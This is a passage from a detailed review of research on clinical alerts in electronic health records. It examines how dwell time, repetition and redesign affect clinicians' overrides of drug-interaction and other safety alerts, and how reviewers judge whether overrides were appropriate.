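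So typing alone can't explain all of the difference in the hospitals. Changed orders could explain some of the rest, and so could the rarity and difficulty of safety alerts. According to Elias and colleagues, 59 of the 75 alerts were safety alerts, but they made up only 4.3% of all firings. (The lists in the paper's appendix add up to 96 alerts, not 75, so the exact count is uncertain.) On average, a clinician at Duke saw about one and a half safety alerts a month, spread over 59 different messages. Most of those messages must have been unfamiliar to whoever received them, except in specialties such as anaesthesia, where the same few may come up often. Safety alerts are also harder to work through. For example, a warning that a patient seems to need irradiated blood, with a list of replacement orders to choose from, takes more thought than a notice that nobody has been named for follow-up.

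Extra time on an unfamiliar or difficult alert reflects some attention to it, unlike extra time spent typing. But it doesn't show that the clinician stayed because the danger was greater. To separate these explanations, a study would have to compare safety alerts and routine alerts that are equally rare, equally long and closed with the same click. The Duke data don't allow that comparison.

Dwell times for drug-interaction alerts may also include time spent responding to the alert. The 8 seconds that McDaniel and colleagues measured at a children's hospital is much longer than the 2.4 seconds for a typical hospital alert at Duke, but close to the 7.1 seconds for an alert that needed a typed or menu response. If the children's hospital asked for an override reason, as many hospitals do, clinicians spent much of the 8 seconds giving one. Dwell times from two hospitals therefore can't be safely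 compared without knowing what each alert required before it would close.

### Making people take longer

Elias and colleagues recommend that critical alerts require several steps to close, since this may increase the time a clinician spends thinking about the danger. The extra steps would certainly increase dwell time, but it is less clear that they would increase thought, given the blank reason fields at the Veterans Affairs centres and the false reasons confirmed by password at Leuven. TechTarget, a trade publisher, reports a similar result from a Yale University review of hard stops. One tool required clinicians to enter information before they could continue, and many took the fastest way through, even when this left inaccurate and contradictory notes in the patient's record. These clinicians would have longer logged dwell times than colleagues who dismissed an ordinary pop-up in one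 click.

Closing an alert quickly does not always save time. In the cancer clinics that Chen and colleagues studied, staff who postponed the smoking alert spent no less time on it than staff who completed it, partly because the postponed alert came back.

### Redesigned alerts that took less time

An alert window that is easier to use can shorten dwell time, just as typing can lengthen it. Russ, Zillich and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Applying human factors principles to alert design increases efficiency and reduces prescribing errors* with 20 prescribers (14 physicians, four clinical pharmacists and two nurse practitioners) from one Veterans Affairs medical centre. They built two copies of a mock record system, one with the agency's existing alerts and one with alerts they had redesigned.

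The existing alerts gave warnings in running text, inside a box that prescribers had to scroll if the text was long. Most appeared twice, once when the prescriber entered the order and again at signing. The redesigned window put the same kinds of warning (allergies, drug interactions and poor kidney function) in a table, grew to fit the text, and appeared only once. It also showed some patient information that prescribers would otherwise have had to look up, such as the details of an earlier drug reaction.

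Each prescriber worked through the same three invented patients with both designs, at least two weeks apart, and half the prescribers started with the old design. The patients' prescriptions could set off 19 alerts, 11 of them for drug interactions. A pharmacist and a physician had listed the correct and incorrect responses beforehand. Ignoring a valid alert and acting on an inappropriate one both counted as errors, so a prescriber couldn't score well by obeying every alert.

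Prescribers made a median of 4 errors with the old alerts and 2 with the new ones, out of a possible 11. For the third patient, they spent a median of 85 seconds on the old alerts and 56 on the new ones. They did better with the new design even though they had at least a year's experience with the old one and no training on the new one. A short time is ambiguous by itself, so Russ and colleagues counted the time saved as a real gain only because errors had also fallen.

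The times are totals for all of the alert windows a prescriber saw with that patient, including repeats. Since the new design didn't show alerts a second time, some of the 29 seconds saved came from windows that no longer opened. The time per window may have fallen by less, or not at all. The researchers also changed many features at once, so the study can't show whether the table, the added patient details or the removal of repeat alerts contributed most to the improvement.

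Russ and colleagues recorded the screens and asked the prescribers to think aloud during the first two cases. With the old design, six prescribers missed a total of 19 alerts because the text was below the visible part of the scrolling box. Two of these were valid warnings about critical interactions. A hospital log would have recorded an ordinary dwell time for each of the 19, although the prescriber never saw the message.

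The recordings also show that how a prescriber closes an alert can differ from what they intended. At the old signing window, 12 of the 20 said they intended to cancel a drug but never pressed the button that completed the cancellation, so the order stood. The researchers didn't count these as prescribing errors because the live system would have shown an error message at that point. With the new window, two prescribers said they wanted to go ahead with an order and then clicked "cancel". In a log, the 12 would appear to have overridden the alert and the two to have followed it.

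Nobody in the study appeared to click past an alert without examining it. The prescribers knew the researchers were comparing alert designs, and the facilitator reminded them to speak if they fell silent at an alert, so they were probably more attentive than they would be in a busy clinic. They still made a median of four errors with the old alerts. People can spend time looking at a warning and still respond wrongly, and no rule based on dwell time would catch those errors.

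### Grouping the alerts in one place

A trial in Geneva measured attention more directly, with a camera that tracked where people looked. In *How Regrouping Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry Layout Influences Physicians’ Prescription Behavior*, Wipfli, Ehrler and colleagues (2016) recruited 19 physicians and three medical students who used the hospital's ordering system. Each worked with two layouts. In the classic layout, which closely resembled the hospital's own system, an alert appeared next to whatever had triggered it. In the new layout, all alerts went into a table at the bottom of the screen, where the user could open, postpone or reject them. In both layouts, only severe and urgent alerts interrupted the work.

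With the grouped alerts, users spent a mean of 70.6 seconds looking at alerts, compared with 119.7 before. They finished each case sooner (117 seconds versus 146) and looked back and forth between the alerts and the prescription less often. They also opened fewer alerts (4.4 versus 7.1) and rejected more (1.9 versus 0.7), probably because the table let them reject an alert without opening it.

The trial didn't measure whether the prescriptions were right. Its closest measure was the number of prescriptions that users removed or stopped, which was 2.9 with the classic layout and 2.3 with the grouped one. The difference was not statistically significant, and Wipfli and colleagues take this as evidence that the extra looking had no effect on what people did about the alerts. With only 21 users analysed, and counts that varied widely between them, the trial could easily have missed a real drop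 of a fifth. It found no sign that grouping the alerts did harm, but it didn't show that the quality of prescribing stayed the same.

The looking times are uncertain. If the 119.7 seconds refers to one case, as the 146 seconds does, users of the classic layout spent about four fifths of their time looking at alerts, which is hard to believe because they were also entering prescriptions. The alert areas in that layout were the places where an alert would appear, so for some of that time users may have been looking at other parts of the form. Users preferred the classic layout even though it took them longer. They rated it 5.3 out of 7, against 4.4 for the grouped alerts, and tended to think it was more efficient. Familiarity may explain much of this.

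### The same idea with real patients

Both experiments used invented patients. *User-Centered Design Improves the Usability of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (Luna, Rizzato Lede and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that randomly assigned physicians at the Hospital Italiano de Buenos Aires to one of two interaction alerts in daily use. The old window named the two drugs, briefly explained the risk, and let the physician cancel the prescription or ignore the alert. The new window, which physicians had helped to design, began with a recommendation and let them prescribe an alternative, cancel either drug, or keep both. If they kept both, it asked for a justification and for monitoring. In an earlier laboratory test, the same team had found the new window faster and better at preventing errors.

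It was faster on the wards and in the clinics too. The median time to close the alert was 10 seconds with the new window and 17 with the old one. But physicians who saw the new window kept the prescription in 70% of cases, against 50% for the old, the opposite of what the laboratory test had suggested. (The paper's abstract describes the new window as more effective but less efficient, which is the reverse of what its tables show.)

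A higher share of kept prescriptions isn't necessarily worse for patients. Some of the 12 physicians the team interviewed said they went ahead with both drugs and then watched the patient for harm, which the team named "safe omission". The new window encouraged this by prompting physicians to monitor the patient, an option the old one didn't offer. Luna and colleagues didn't check whether the monitoring took place, so the trial can't show whether the faster alert led to better prescribing or merely to more overrides. Their breakdown by severity doesn't settle this either, because its figures for the new window cover only 119 of the 142 alerts.

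The times are still useful because they come from drug-interaction alerts in real use. Both are longer than the 8 seconds in the American data, perhaps partly because the alerts were rare. The hospital showed only 310 of them in 17 months, all for the two most serious grades of interaction, and it had switched off its interaction alerts more than three years before the trial began. Its physicians were seeing an unusual warning, much as Duke's clinicians were when a safety alert appeared.

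An alert that clinicians view only briefly can still change what they prescribe. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes a pop-up for outpatients with bacterial sinusitis. Clinicians took a median of 7 seconds to acknowledge it (interquartile range 4 to 15), which is close to the times for interaction alerts that prescribers mostly override. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7%, while the alert ran silently in the background, to 30% once it appeared on the screen. The study compared two periods and was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed to the rise. The researchers also checked supportive care for sinusitis, which the alert was not meant to affect, and found no significant change. Clinicians bypassed the alert 58 times, and 47 of those prescriptions fell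 short of the best treatment, mostly in how long it lasted. The study gives one median for all responses, so it doesn't show whether clinicians who bypassed the alert were quicker than those who followed it.

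## How dwell time falls as alerts repeat

Duke's logs also captured the first months of a completely new alert. It opened in outpatient clinics when a patient came in with uncontrolled blood pressure. The clinician had to acknowledge the reading and then pick an explanation or a planned response from a list, or type one. The median dwell time was 10 seconds in the first two months. It fell to 6 seconds in the third month and stayed there for the rest of the study. Elias and colleagues describe this as a natural experiment in how clinicians get used to an alert. (They also planned to track a new alert about atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, but they give results only for blood pressure.)

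The message stayed the same throughout, so the fall is better evidence of familiarity than the gap that McDaniel and colleagues found between common and rare drug pairs. But it doesn't show whether the 4 seconds clinicians saved came from reading the message, finding their way around the list or deciding what to do about the patient. At first they had to do all three. A few weeks later they knew the message and the list, and only the patient was new. Six seconds is also the clinic median for alerts that needed a typed or menu response, so clinicians may have spent most of that time entering the response.

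The medians are also grouped by calendar month, regardless of how often each clinician had seen the alert. By the third month, a clinician with many hypertensive patients may have seen it dozens of times, while a colleague may have seen it only twice. To measure the effect of familiarity, a researcher has to number each clinician's viewings from the first.

### A catheter alert that kept coming back

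Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, numbered the viewings of one alert at a Singapore hospital campus with a 700-bed general hospital and a 400-bed community hospital. The alert concerned urinary catheters, tubes that drain the bladder and can cause infection if they stay in too long. It appeared whenever a physician opened the record of a patient who had had a catheter for an extended period. The physician could order the catheter's removal, give a reason for keeping it, or dismiss the alert. A removal order or a reason stopped the alert, but after a dismissal it came back the next time the physician opened the record.

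The hospital built the alert itself, and it looked different from the system's other alerts. The data begin in March 2017, when the hospital switched the alert on, so they include every physician's first viewing. By December 2018 the alert had opened 66,049 times, for 1,152 physicians and 1,874 patients. Physicians dismissed it 91.2% of the time, usually very quickly.

| Dismissed in | Alerts | Share of all alerts | Share of dismissed alerts |
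|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | 8,750 | 13.2% | 14.5% |
| Under 2 seconds | 37,546 | 56.8% | 62.3% |
| Under 3 seconds | 47,890 | 72.5% | 79.5% |

Physicians spent a mean of 5.90 seconds on the alert the first time they saw it and 2.43 seconds the sixtieth time, a fall of 59%. Interns, residents, fellows and attending physicians had a similar spread of times.

The paper mentions no cut-off for excluding abandoned screens, but such screens probably didn't distort these means much. The 95% confidence interval for the first viewing is narrow, from 5.46 to 6.34 seconds. One alert left open for 20 minutes among the 1,152 first viewings would have added about a second to the mean and made the interval several times wider.

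The figure for the sixtieth viewing probably reflects only a minority of the physicians. The physicians received an average of 57 alerts each, but one received 669, so most must have received fewer than 57. Wang and colleagues give the average as 84.9, which seems to be an average over alerts, so physicians who received more alerts count more. The interval for the sixtieth viewing is wider, from 1.75 to 3.10 seconds, as expected with fewer physicians.

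### What the habit formula measures

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether habit explained the dismissals. A habit is hard to observe in a log, so they calculated a number called habit strength from each physician's past responses, using a formula from psychological models of learning:

H(t+1) = H(t) + α × (a(t) − H(t))

H(t) is the physician's habit strength when alert number t appears. The term a(t) is 1 if the physician dismisses that alert and 0 if the physician does anything else. The learning rate α sets how far each response moves the habit strength. Every physician starts at 0. (The web version of the article by Wang and colleagues omits the minus sign, and a physician who starts at 0 would then stay at 0 for ever. The PDF has the formula as above.)

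Each dismissal moves habit strength a fraction α of the remaining distance to 1. With α at 0.1, habit strength rises from 0 to 0.1 after the first dismissal, 0.19 after the second and 0.271 after the third. After n dismissals in a row, it is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. Wang and colleagues ran the analysis with three values of α rather than estimating it from their data. The three values give quite different habit strengths for the same physician.

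| Responses so far | α = 0.01 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dismissal | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 5 dismissals | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| 20 dismissals | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| 20 dismissals, then one reason given | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| 60 dismissals | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Habit strength is a running average of past dismissals that gives recent ones more weight. It doesn't account for how long the physician looked at an alert or why they dismissed it. On a ward where nearly every patient needs a catheter for a good medical reason, a physician might consider each patient and then click "dismiss" because it is quicker than entering the reason. Their habit strength would rise exactly as it would for a physician who never looks. Wang and colleagues report that simpler measures, such as the physician's past dismissal rate, gave similar results.

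One of the study's stated findings, that earlier dismissals lead to greater habit strength, is true by definition, because the formula adds to habit strength after every dismissal. The real test is whether habit strength predicts the next response. The study tested this with a regression that compares each physician's alerts with the same physician's other alerts, so lasting differences between physicians don't affect the result. When habit strength was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the physician would dismiss the next alert were 64% to 81% higher, depending on α. The odds of a dismissal in under a second were 36% to 51% higher.

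Wang and colleagues conclude that the pattern holds at all levels of seniority, but the evidence is weaker for fellows. The odds ratio for dismissal was 3.2 for interns, 2.6 for residents, 1.8 for attending physicians and 1.6 for fellows, where 1 would mean no association. The confidence interval for fellows was 0.37 to 2.81, so at α = 0.05 the data on fellows are compatible with no association.

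### Eighteen words in under three seconds

Wang and colleagues also take the short times as evidence that physicians were responding automatically. They reason that a physician who closes the window in under a second is unlikely to have assessed its content.

The alert included an 18-word guideline sentence stating that urinary tract infections make up 30% of the infections patients pick up in health care, and that about 75% of those urinary tract infections are related to catheters. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most adults between 175 and 300. At the average speed, the guideline sentence takes about 4.5 seconds to read.

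| Way of reading | Words per minute | Time for 18 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the usual range | 175 | 6.2 s |
| Average | 238 | 4.5 s |
| Fast end of the usual range | 300 | 3.6 s |
| Skimming | 450 | 2.4 s |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 1.7 s |

These times cover only one sentence. The window also contained a request to assess the patient and several possible responses, and the physician had to click. People who read English as a second language read it more slowly on average, and some of the physicians in Singapore may be among them.

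The first time physicians saw the alert, they kept it open for a mean of 5.90 seconds, over a second longer than an average reader needs to read its sentence. At the sixtieth viewing, the mean had fallen to 2.43 seconds, about the time it takes to skim the sentence. Across all viewings, physicians dismissed at least 72.5% of the alerts before even a fast reader could have finished the sentence.

However, a physician who knew the guideline sentence did not need to reread it on the sixtieth viewing, because it was the same each time. They only had to recognise the window. The patient was often the same too. Physicians received about eight of these alerts per patient on average, so one who decided on Monday to leave the catheter in could see the alert about that decision several more times by Friday. Reading speed is a fair test of the first viewing, when the text is new. By the sixtieth, the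 question is whether the physician thought about this patient's catheter, which they could have done before the window opened.

Physicians may also have dismissed the alert quickly because it appeared when they opened the patient's record, usually to do something else. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described quickly dismissing alerts that open with the chart. One said they open a chart with a specific goal and that updating the patient's resuscitation status is not a priority at that moment. In Singapore, almost half of the catheter alerts appeared during ward rounds, when physicians move from patient to patient. Some may have clicked "dismiss" to mean "later", knowing the alert would return.

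### Who is still counted at the sixtieth viewing

Dwell time fell from 5.90 to 2.43 seconds as the alert repeated, but physicians may not have sped up with practice as much as this suggests. The alert came back only if a physician dismissed it, so those who often dismissed it saw it many more times than those who gave a reason. The average for late viewings therefore over-represents frequent dismissers, and dismissing the alert takes one click, which is faster than giving a reason.

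An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two physicians each have ten patients with catheters, and neither physician's speed ever changes. Dr A always gives a reason, which takes 10 seconds, and the alert doesn't return for that patient. Dr B dismisses the alert in 2 seconds each time and sees it eight times for each patient.

| Viewing number | Dr A | Dr B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
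| 1 to 10 | 10 s | 2 s | 6 s |
| 11 to 80 | no more alerts | 2 s | 2 s |

The average falls from 6 seconds to 2 even though nobody learned anything. These numbers were chosen to resemble the Singapore result, so they show only that this kind of selection could produce such a fall.

The mixture of physicians is unlikely to explain the whole fall in dwell time. Physicians in the study gave a reason or ordered removal for 5,813 alerts, about three per patient, which suggests that a response stopped the alert only for the physician who gave it, or only for a while. Differences between physicians accounted for 72% of the variation in dismissal that the regression's other factors left unexplained, so some physicians consistently dismissed alerts and others did not, as the problem in the example requires. But differences between physicians accounted for only 16% of the unexplained variation in dwell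 time. Most of that variation was between one alert and the next.

Wang and colleagues' regressions also linked stronger habits to shorter dwell times. When they pooled all physicians, dwell time was about 2.4 seconds shorter at a habit strength of 1 than at 0. When they compared each physician only with himself or herself, the difference was about 1.2 seconds and missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P < .10). So roughly half of the pooled association came from differences between physicians.

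The 1.2 seconds could account for about a third of the 3.5-second fall in the averages. With α at 0.05, a physician who dismisses 60 alerts in a row reaches a habit strength of 0.95, which would correspond to a drop in dwell time of about 1.1 seconds. This comparison is rough because the regression also adjusts for how many alerts the physician had seen, and that adjustment may absorb some of the effect of practice. The remaining two thirds could come from practice that the formula doesn't capture or from the changing group of physicians.

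Wang and colleagues state that their study doesn't establish a causal relationship between habit and dismissal. They had data on only one alert, and could adjust for fatigue only by counting the patients with catheter alerts each physician saw that day, which leaves out every other alert in the system. A cleaner analysis would plot dwell times from the first viewing to the last for only the physicians who eventually reached sixty viewings, counting only dismissals.

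They also suggest varying the look of alerts by risk and refreshing it from time to time, since habits depend on a stable cue. This change could serve as an experiment: if physicians slowed down afterward, it would show that the familiar appearance had been helping them respond quickly, though part of any slowdown would be time spent finding the buttons again.

### An experiment that fixed the number of alerts

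In an experiment, researchers can set how many alerts each person sees, which removes the problem of people who dismiss alerts seeing more of them. Baysari and colleagues did this with 127 university students of medicine, other sciences or psychology. They chose students because they had never used a prescribing system, whereas any practising doctor would have had years of experience with alerts.

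Each student had a 15-minute lesson in the training version of a commercial prescribing system used in Australian hospitals, then entered orders for fictional patients. Students were to override irrelevant alerts and cancel the order if an alert pointed to a mistake. A penicillin alert, for instance, was relevant if the patient was allergic to penicillin. The screen and a task sheet gave the facts needed to judge this. The researchers told the students the study was about how easy the system was to use, so that they wouldn't pay special attention to the alerts, and asked them to work as fast as possible.

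In the first phase, every student entered 60 orders. Alerts appeared on 6, 30 or 48 of them (10%, 50% or 80%), depending on the student's group. At each alert rate, one group saw mostly relevant alerts and another saw mostly irrelevant ones, making six groups. In the second phase, everyone entered the same 20 orders and saw the same ten alerts, half of them relevant. The researchers analysed only this phase, so they could attribute differences in dwell time between groups to the alerts students had seen earlier.

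| Alerts seen in the first phase | Median dwell time in the second phase | Middle half | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.6 s | 9.0–25.8 s | 86.7% |
| 30 | 10.8 s | 6.0–18.6 s | 91.1% |
| 48 | 10.2 s | 5.4–16.8 s | 86.2% |

Students who had seen 30 alerts closed the later ones about 5 seconds faster than students who had seen 6. Another 18 alerts changed the time by only 0.6 seconds, the smallest step in the study's timing. Like the Duke clinicians, the students sped up early and then levelled off. If this pattern holds, a cut in alerts as small as the one Schreiber and colleagues studied would hardly make prescribers spend longer on each alert.

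The relevance of the earlier alerts had no detectable effect on dwell time or on correct responses. This doesn't fit well with the usual account of alert fatigue, which blames irrelevant alerts for much of the problem. Baysari and colleagues suggest that the students couldn't learn how reliable the alerts were because nobody told them whether their responses were right. The students may also have had too little clinical knowledge to notice which alerts were pointless, whereas a prescriber who has seen the same useless warning for years probably would.

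Baysari and colleagues think students who saw many alerts responded faster because they learned that they didn't need to spend time on the content, since an override let them continue the order and had no bad consequences. Practice with the layout of the window and the task sheet explains the faster responses at least as well, and the students' accuracy makes the researchers' explanation doubtful. Half of the ten alerts called for an override and half for a cancellation, so a student who overrode everything without reading would have been right 50% of the time. The groups scored between 86% and 91%, and the faster groups did about as well as the slow one, so they must have taken in enough of each alert to tell the two kinds apart.

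The students leaned somewhat towards overriding. The odds of a correct response were 4.5 times higher when the right answer was to override than when it was to cancel. With 88% correct overall, this works out at roughly 95% correct for overrides and 81% for cancellations. Cancelling an order left a gap in the list of medicines the students had to complete. The paper describes the same pressure on doctors, who often regard alerts as an obstacle to prescribing. Judging by overall accuracy, the tendency to override was no stronger in the groups that had seen more alerts.

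Dwell time was also unrelated to whether a response was correct (p = 0.9), but taking longer may still help. Students probably look longer at alerts that confuse them and also get those wrong more often, which could hide a benefit from taking care over alerts they understand. The alerts were also fairly easy, because the researchers had chosen ones that students could manage, so there were few errors for dwell time to predict.

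As in the study by McDaniel and colleagues, the test seems to have treated each alert as a separate observation, which makes the difference in dwell time look more certain than it is. The average ranks are consistent with a test on about 1,243 alerts, but these came from only 127 students, about 40 in each alert-rate group. The 5-second gap is large enough that it may well remain significant in a test that counts each student once, but the reported p-value of less than 0.001 doesn't establish that.

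The students had no real patients, worked for a single session and faced no consequences for overriding an alert. The researchers didn't check whether the students read the patient details needed to judge relevance. None of the groups received feedback, so the experiment can't test the researchers' proposal that telling prescribers what happened after an override would make them read more carefully. It is still the best evidence that repetition itself shortens dwell time, because the students' responses didn't affect how many alerts they saw.

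### Repetition and what clinicians decide

Faster responses would matter less if clinicians kept making the same decisions. Several larger studies followed decisions as alerts accumulated, but none measured dwell time.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to distinguish two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which clinicians receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert has less effect each time the same clinician sees it. A hospital would treat overload by removing useless alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

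The data came from 112 physicians and nurse practitioners in a network of primary care clinics in and around New York City, between January 2010 and June 2013. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as those for vaccines and cancer screening, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Ancker and colleagues counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year. About a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts were repeats.

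Clinicians who saw a higher share of repeated reminders accepted fewer reminders. The acceptance rate was 10% lower for every extra five percentage points of repeats and 30% lower for every additional reminder per visit. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so being busy in general didn't seem to matter. Ancker and colleagues conclude that a high share of uninformative alerts, combined with complex patients, makes clinicians less responsive.

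The cause may also run the other way, for much the same reason as in Singapore. A clinician who accepts a flu vaccine reminder and gives the vaccine probably won't see it again for that patient that year, while one who ignores it is likely to see it at the patient's next visit. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then see more repeats, even if repeats had no effect on them. Because the study compares clinicians' average rates, it can't separate these possibilities.

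Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation using six reminders that the clinics had introduced during the study. If repetition had desensitised clinicians, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. Only a 2012 flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 followed this pattern, and they think many patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern. Ancker and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts inviting clinicians to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

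These results are compatible with the falling dwell times. Clinicians might spend 10 seconds on a new reminder and 6 seconds on it three months later, and accept it just as often. Checking this would require the dwell time and acceptance rate for the same alert, and neither the Duke study nor the New York study has both.

The New York data are less informative for drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them. After overriding a drug alert once, a clinician overrode 99.9% of its repeats for that patient, but this is little evidence of habit because the rate is hardly above that for drug alerts in general. Clinicians who had accepted the first alert overrode only 58.4% of the repeats, which suggests that later responses depended on the earlier decision about the patient or on the kind of clinician who made it.

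Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, found a slower change at a 2,000-bed hospital in Seoul. Its new record system showed medication warnings as a line of text below the order, with no pop-up to close. Doctors received 2.7 million of these warnings in 18 months, of which 2.8% concerned drug interactions. They overrode 61.9% of all the warnings, leaving the order unchanged. The override rate began to rise after about a year, and averaged 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. It rose more among doctors who received more warnings.

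Cha and colleagues think a year of use may have made doctors familiar with the system and tired of the warnings. But the Duke clinicians had settled into their new pace by the third month, which is hard to reconcile with a change that starts after twelve months. The supplier of the warning rules also updated its database every month, and the system issued warnings at a higher rate after the first year. Some of the extra overrides may therefore have been responses to warnings that doctors had not seen before.

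*Drug Alert Experience and Salience during Medical Residency at Two Healthcare Institutions*, by Gadhiya, Zamora and colleagues, compares physicians in training with different amounts of exposure to alerts. The study examined 52,624 medication alerts that 126 internal medicine residents received between December 2018 and February 2019, covering drug interactions, allergies, duplicate medicines and doses. The table shows how often residents changed or cancelled the order after an alert.

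| Year of training | Pinnacle, Pennsylvania | MetroHealth, Ohio | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18.9% | 9.2% | 11.6% |
| Second | 15.4% | 8.2% | 10.5% |
| Third | 10.4% | 8.1% | 8.9% |

At Pinnacle, the share of alerts that clinicians responded to fell by almost half between the first year and the third. At MetroHealth it fell by about one percentage point, nearly all of it between the first and second years. Third-year residents at MetroHealth saw far fewer alerts a month than second-years (105 against 193) but responded to about the same share. Gadhiya and colleagues take this as a sign of long-term desensitisation, because third-years should have responded to a larger share if the current number of alerts were the main cause.

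However, the study compared first-year and third-year residents during the same three months and didn't follow anyone over time. Senior residents also know more about drugs. They may make fewer of the mistakes that a valid alert would catch, so that more of their alerts are false alarms, and they may be better at recognising those. Gadhiya and colleagues raise this possibility. If they are right, a third-year resident who overrides more alerts than a first-year is making better decisions.

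## Whether quick overrides are wrong overrides

Finding out whether senior residents' overrides are better decisions requires reading the patients' charts. Researchers have done this for several thousand overrides by clinicians of all grades. They call an override appropriate if reviewers using stated criteria later judge it clinically right. If quick overrides were mostly inappropriate, a hospital could use dwell time to find prescribing mistakes.

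### How reviewers reach a verdict

Physicians and pharmacists usually first write criteria for judging overrides of each kind of alert. Two reviewers then independently apply the criteria to the chart, and a third person settles any disagreements. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) gives the criteria that reviewers used for the intensive care units of a large American teaching hospital. Overriding a kidney alert was wrong if the patient's kidneys were impaired and the prescriber hadn't adjusted the dose. Overriding an interaction alert was wrong if the two drugs put the patient at risk of harm, even if that harm was rare.

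The reviewers, a clinical pharmacist and a research assistant, agreed on 94% of the overrides. Some of that agreement is luck. They judged 66% of the overrides appropriate, and two people who handed out verdicts at random in that proportion would agree 55% of the time (0.66 × 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.34). A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the reviewers covered:

κ = (0.94 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.87

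Kappa is usually this high. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, which reviews 23 studies, reports values from 0.79 to 0.97. A high kappa means that two people applied the same criteria in the same way, but it is not evidence that the criteria were good.

The criteria for judging overrides matter most for interaction alerts. The intensive-care reviewers looked only at overrides where the prescriber had chosen "Inaccurate warning" as the reason, and they judged all 15 that concerned interactions to be wrong. Most involved drug pairs that can lengthen the QT interval, so the warning was accurate and there was some risk, which was enough under the criteria to make an override wrong. The researchers accept that the prescribers may have called the alerts inaccurate because intensive care patients are closely monitored anyway.

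Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston studied what were probably the same six units over some of the same months. Their criteria considered the patient's QT interval before treatment and whether the patient had taken the drug before without trouble, and their reviewers judged 82% of interaction overrides appropriate. The 15 overrides were a small and unusual group, which may account for part of the gap between 0% and 82%. But if any risk makes an override wrong, hardly any interaction override can be right. The 23-study review gives a range of 0% to 95% for interaction alerts, although the highest figure in its table is 84%.

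### Sixty-two prescribers who overrode the most

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined interaction alerts in 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The hospitals had spent years removing unhelpful warnings from their system. Prescribers accepted about 40% of the 24,849 alerts they saw between 2009 and 2011, a much higher share than at most hospitals. To override an alert, they had to choose a reason from a short list.

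The researchers ranked prescribers who had received at least 20 alerts by override rate, then drew eight overrides at random from each of the top 62. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. Because the sample covers only the heaviest overriders, the figure may not hold for their colleagues. Someone who overrides nearly everything will also override alerts that a more selective prescriber would have accepted, which suggests that the colleagues' overrides were more often right. But some of the 62 may have overridden so much because their patients set off more pointless alerts.

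A physician and a pharmacist made the first judgement mainly from the drug pair, using reference databases, without opening the patient's chart. They rejected 45 overrides because the pair could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, 34 because of the risk of serotonin syndrome (a dangerous excess of a chemical messenger), and 26 because of the risk to the heart. An override could also pass because of the prescriber's stated reason. From the counts, all 78 overrides with the reason "patient has already tolerated combination" appear to have passed this stage, as do all 80 with the reason "other" and no explanation. Only 156 of the 302 overrides in which the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient or adjust the dose passed.

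A pharmacist then read the charts for the 338 that had passed, to see whether prescribers had done what they said. A physician independently checked 80 of these charts, so the study's kappa of 0.84 applies to this second stage, not to the 68.2%.

| Reason the prescriber chose | Charts read | Chart supported the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60.0%) |
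| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (80.8%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 70 (87.5%) |

Monitoring meant ordering the right test within a set time, such as three weeks for the clotting test that patients on warfarin need. Only about a third of the prescribers who promised to monitor ordered the test in time, although some patients may have had it elsewhere. Overrides with no reason entered were more often justified, because the patient's notes usually contained a plausible reason that the prescriber hadn't typed.

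In total, prescribers carried out the intended action for 214 of the 338. If an override counts as right only when the follow-up happened, 43% of the 496 were right, not 68%. On the other hand, 68% may be too low, because some of the rejected pairs are safe for particular patients. The 23-study review lists another outpatient study from the same three years, with the same 60.2% override rate for interaction alerts. In that study, reviewers judged only 12% of the overrides appropriate. The two studies probably drew on the same alerts, so the difference must come from the criteria or the sampling.

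Slight and colleagues also compared staff groups and found no sign that seniority improves overrides. Staff physicians made half of the sampled overrides. Reviewers judged 58% of these appropriate, against 79% of everyone else's, though the differences between staff groups could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Staff physicians followed through on 47% of their appropriate overrides and the others on 75%, a statistically significant difference. The others included nurses and medical assistants, who may have been prescribing simpler treatment.

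### What the alert was about

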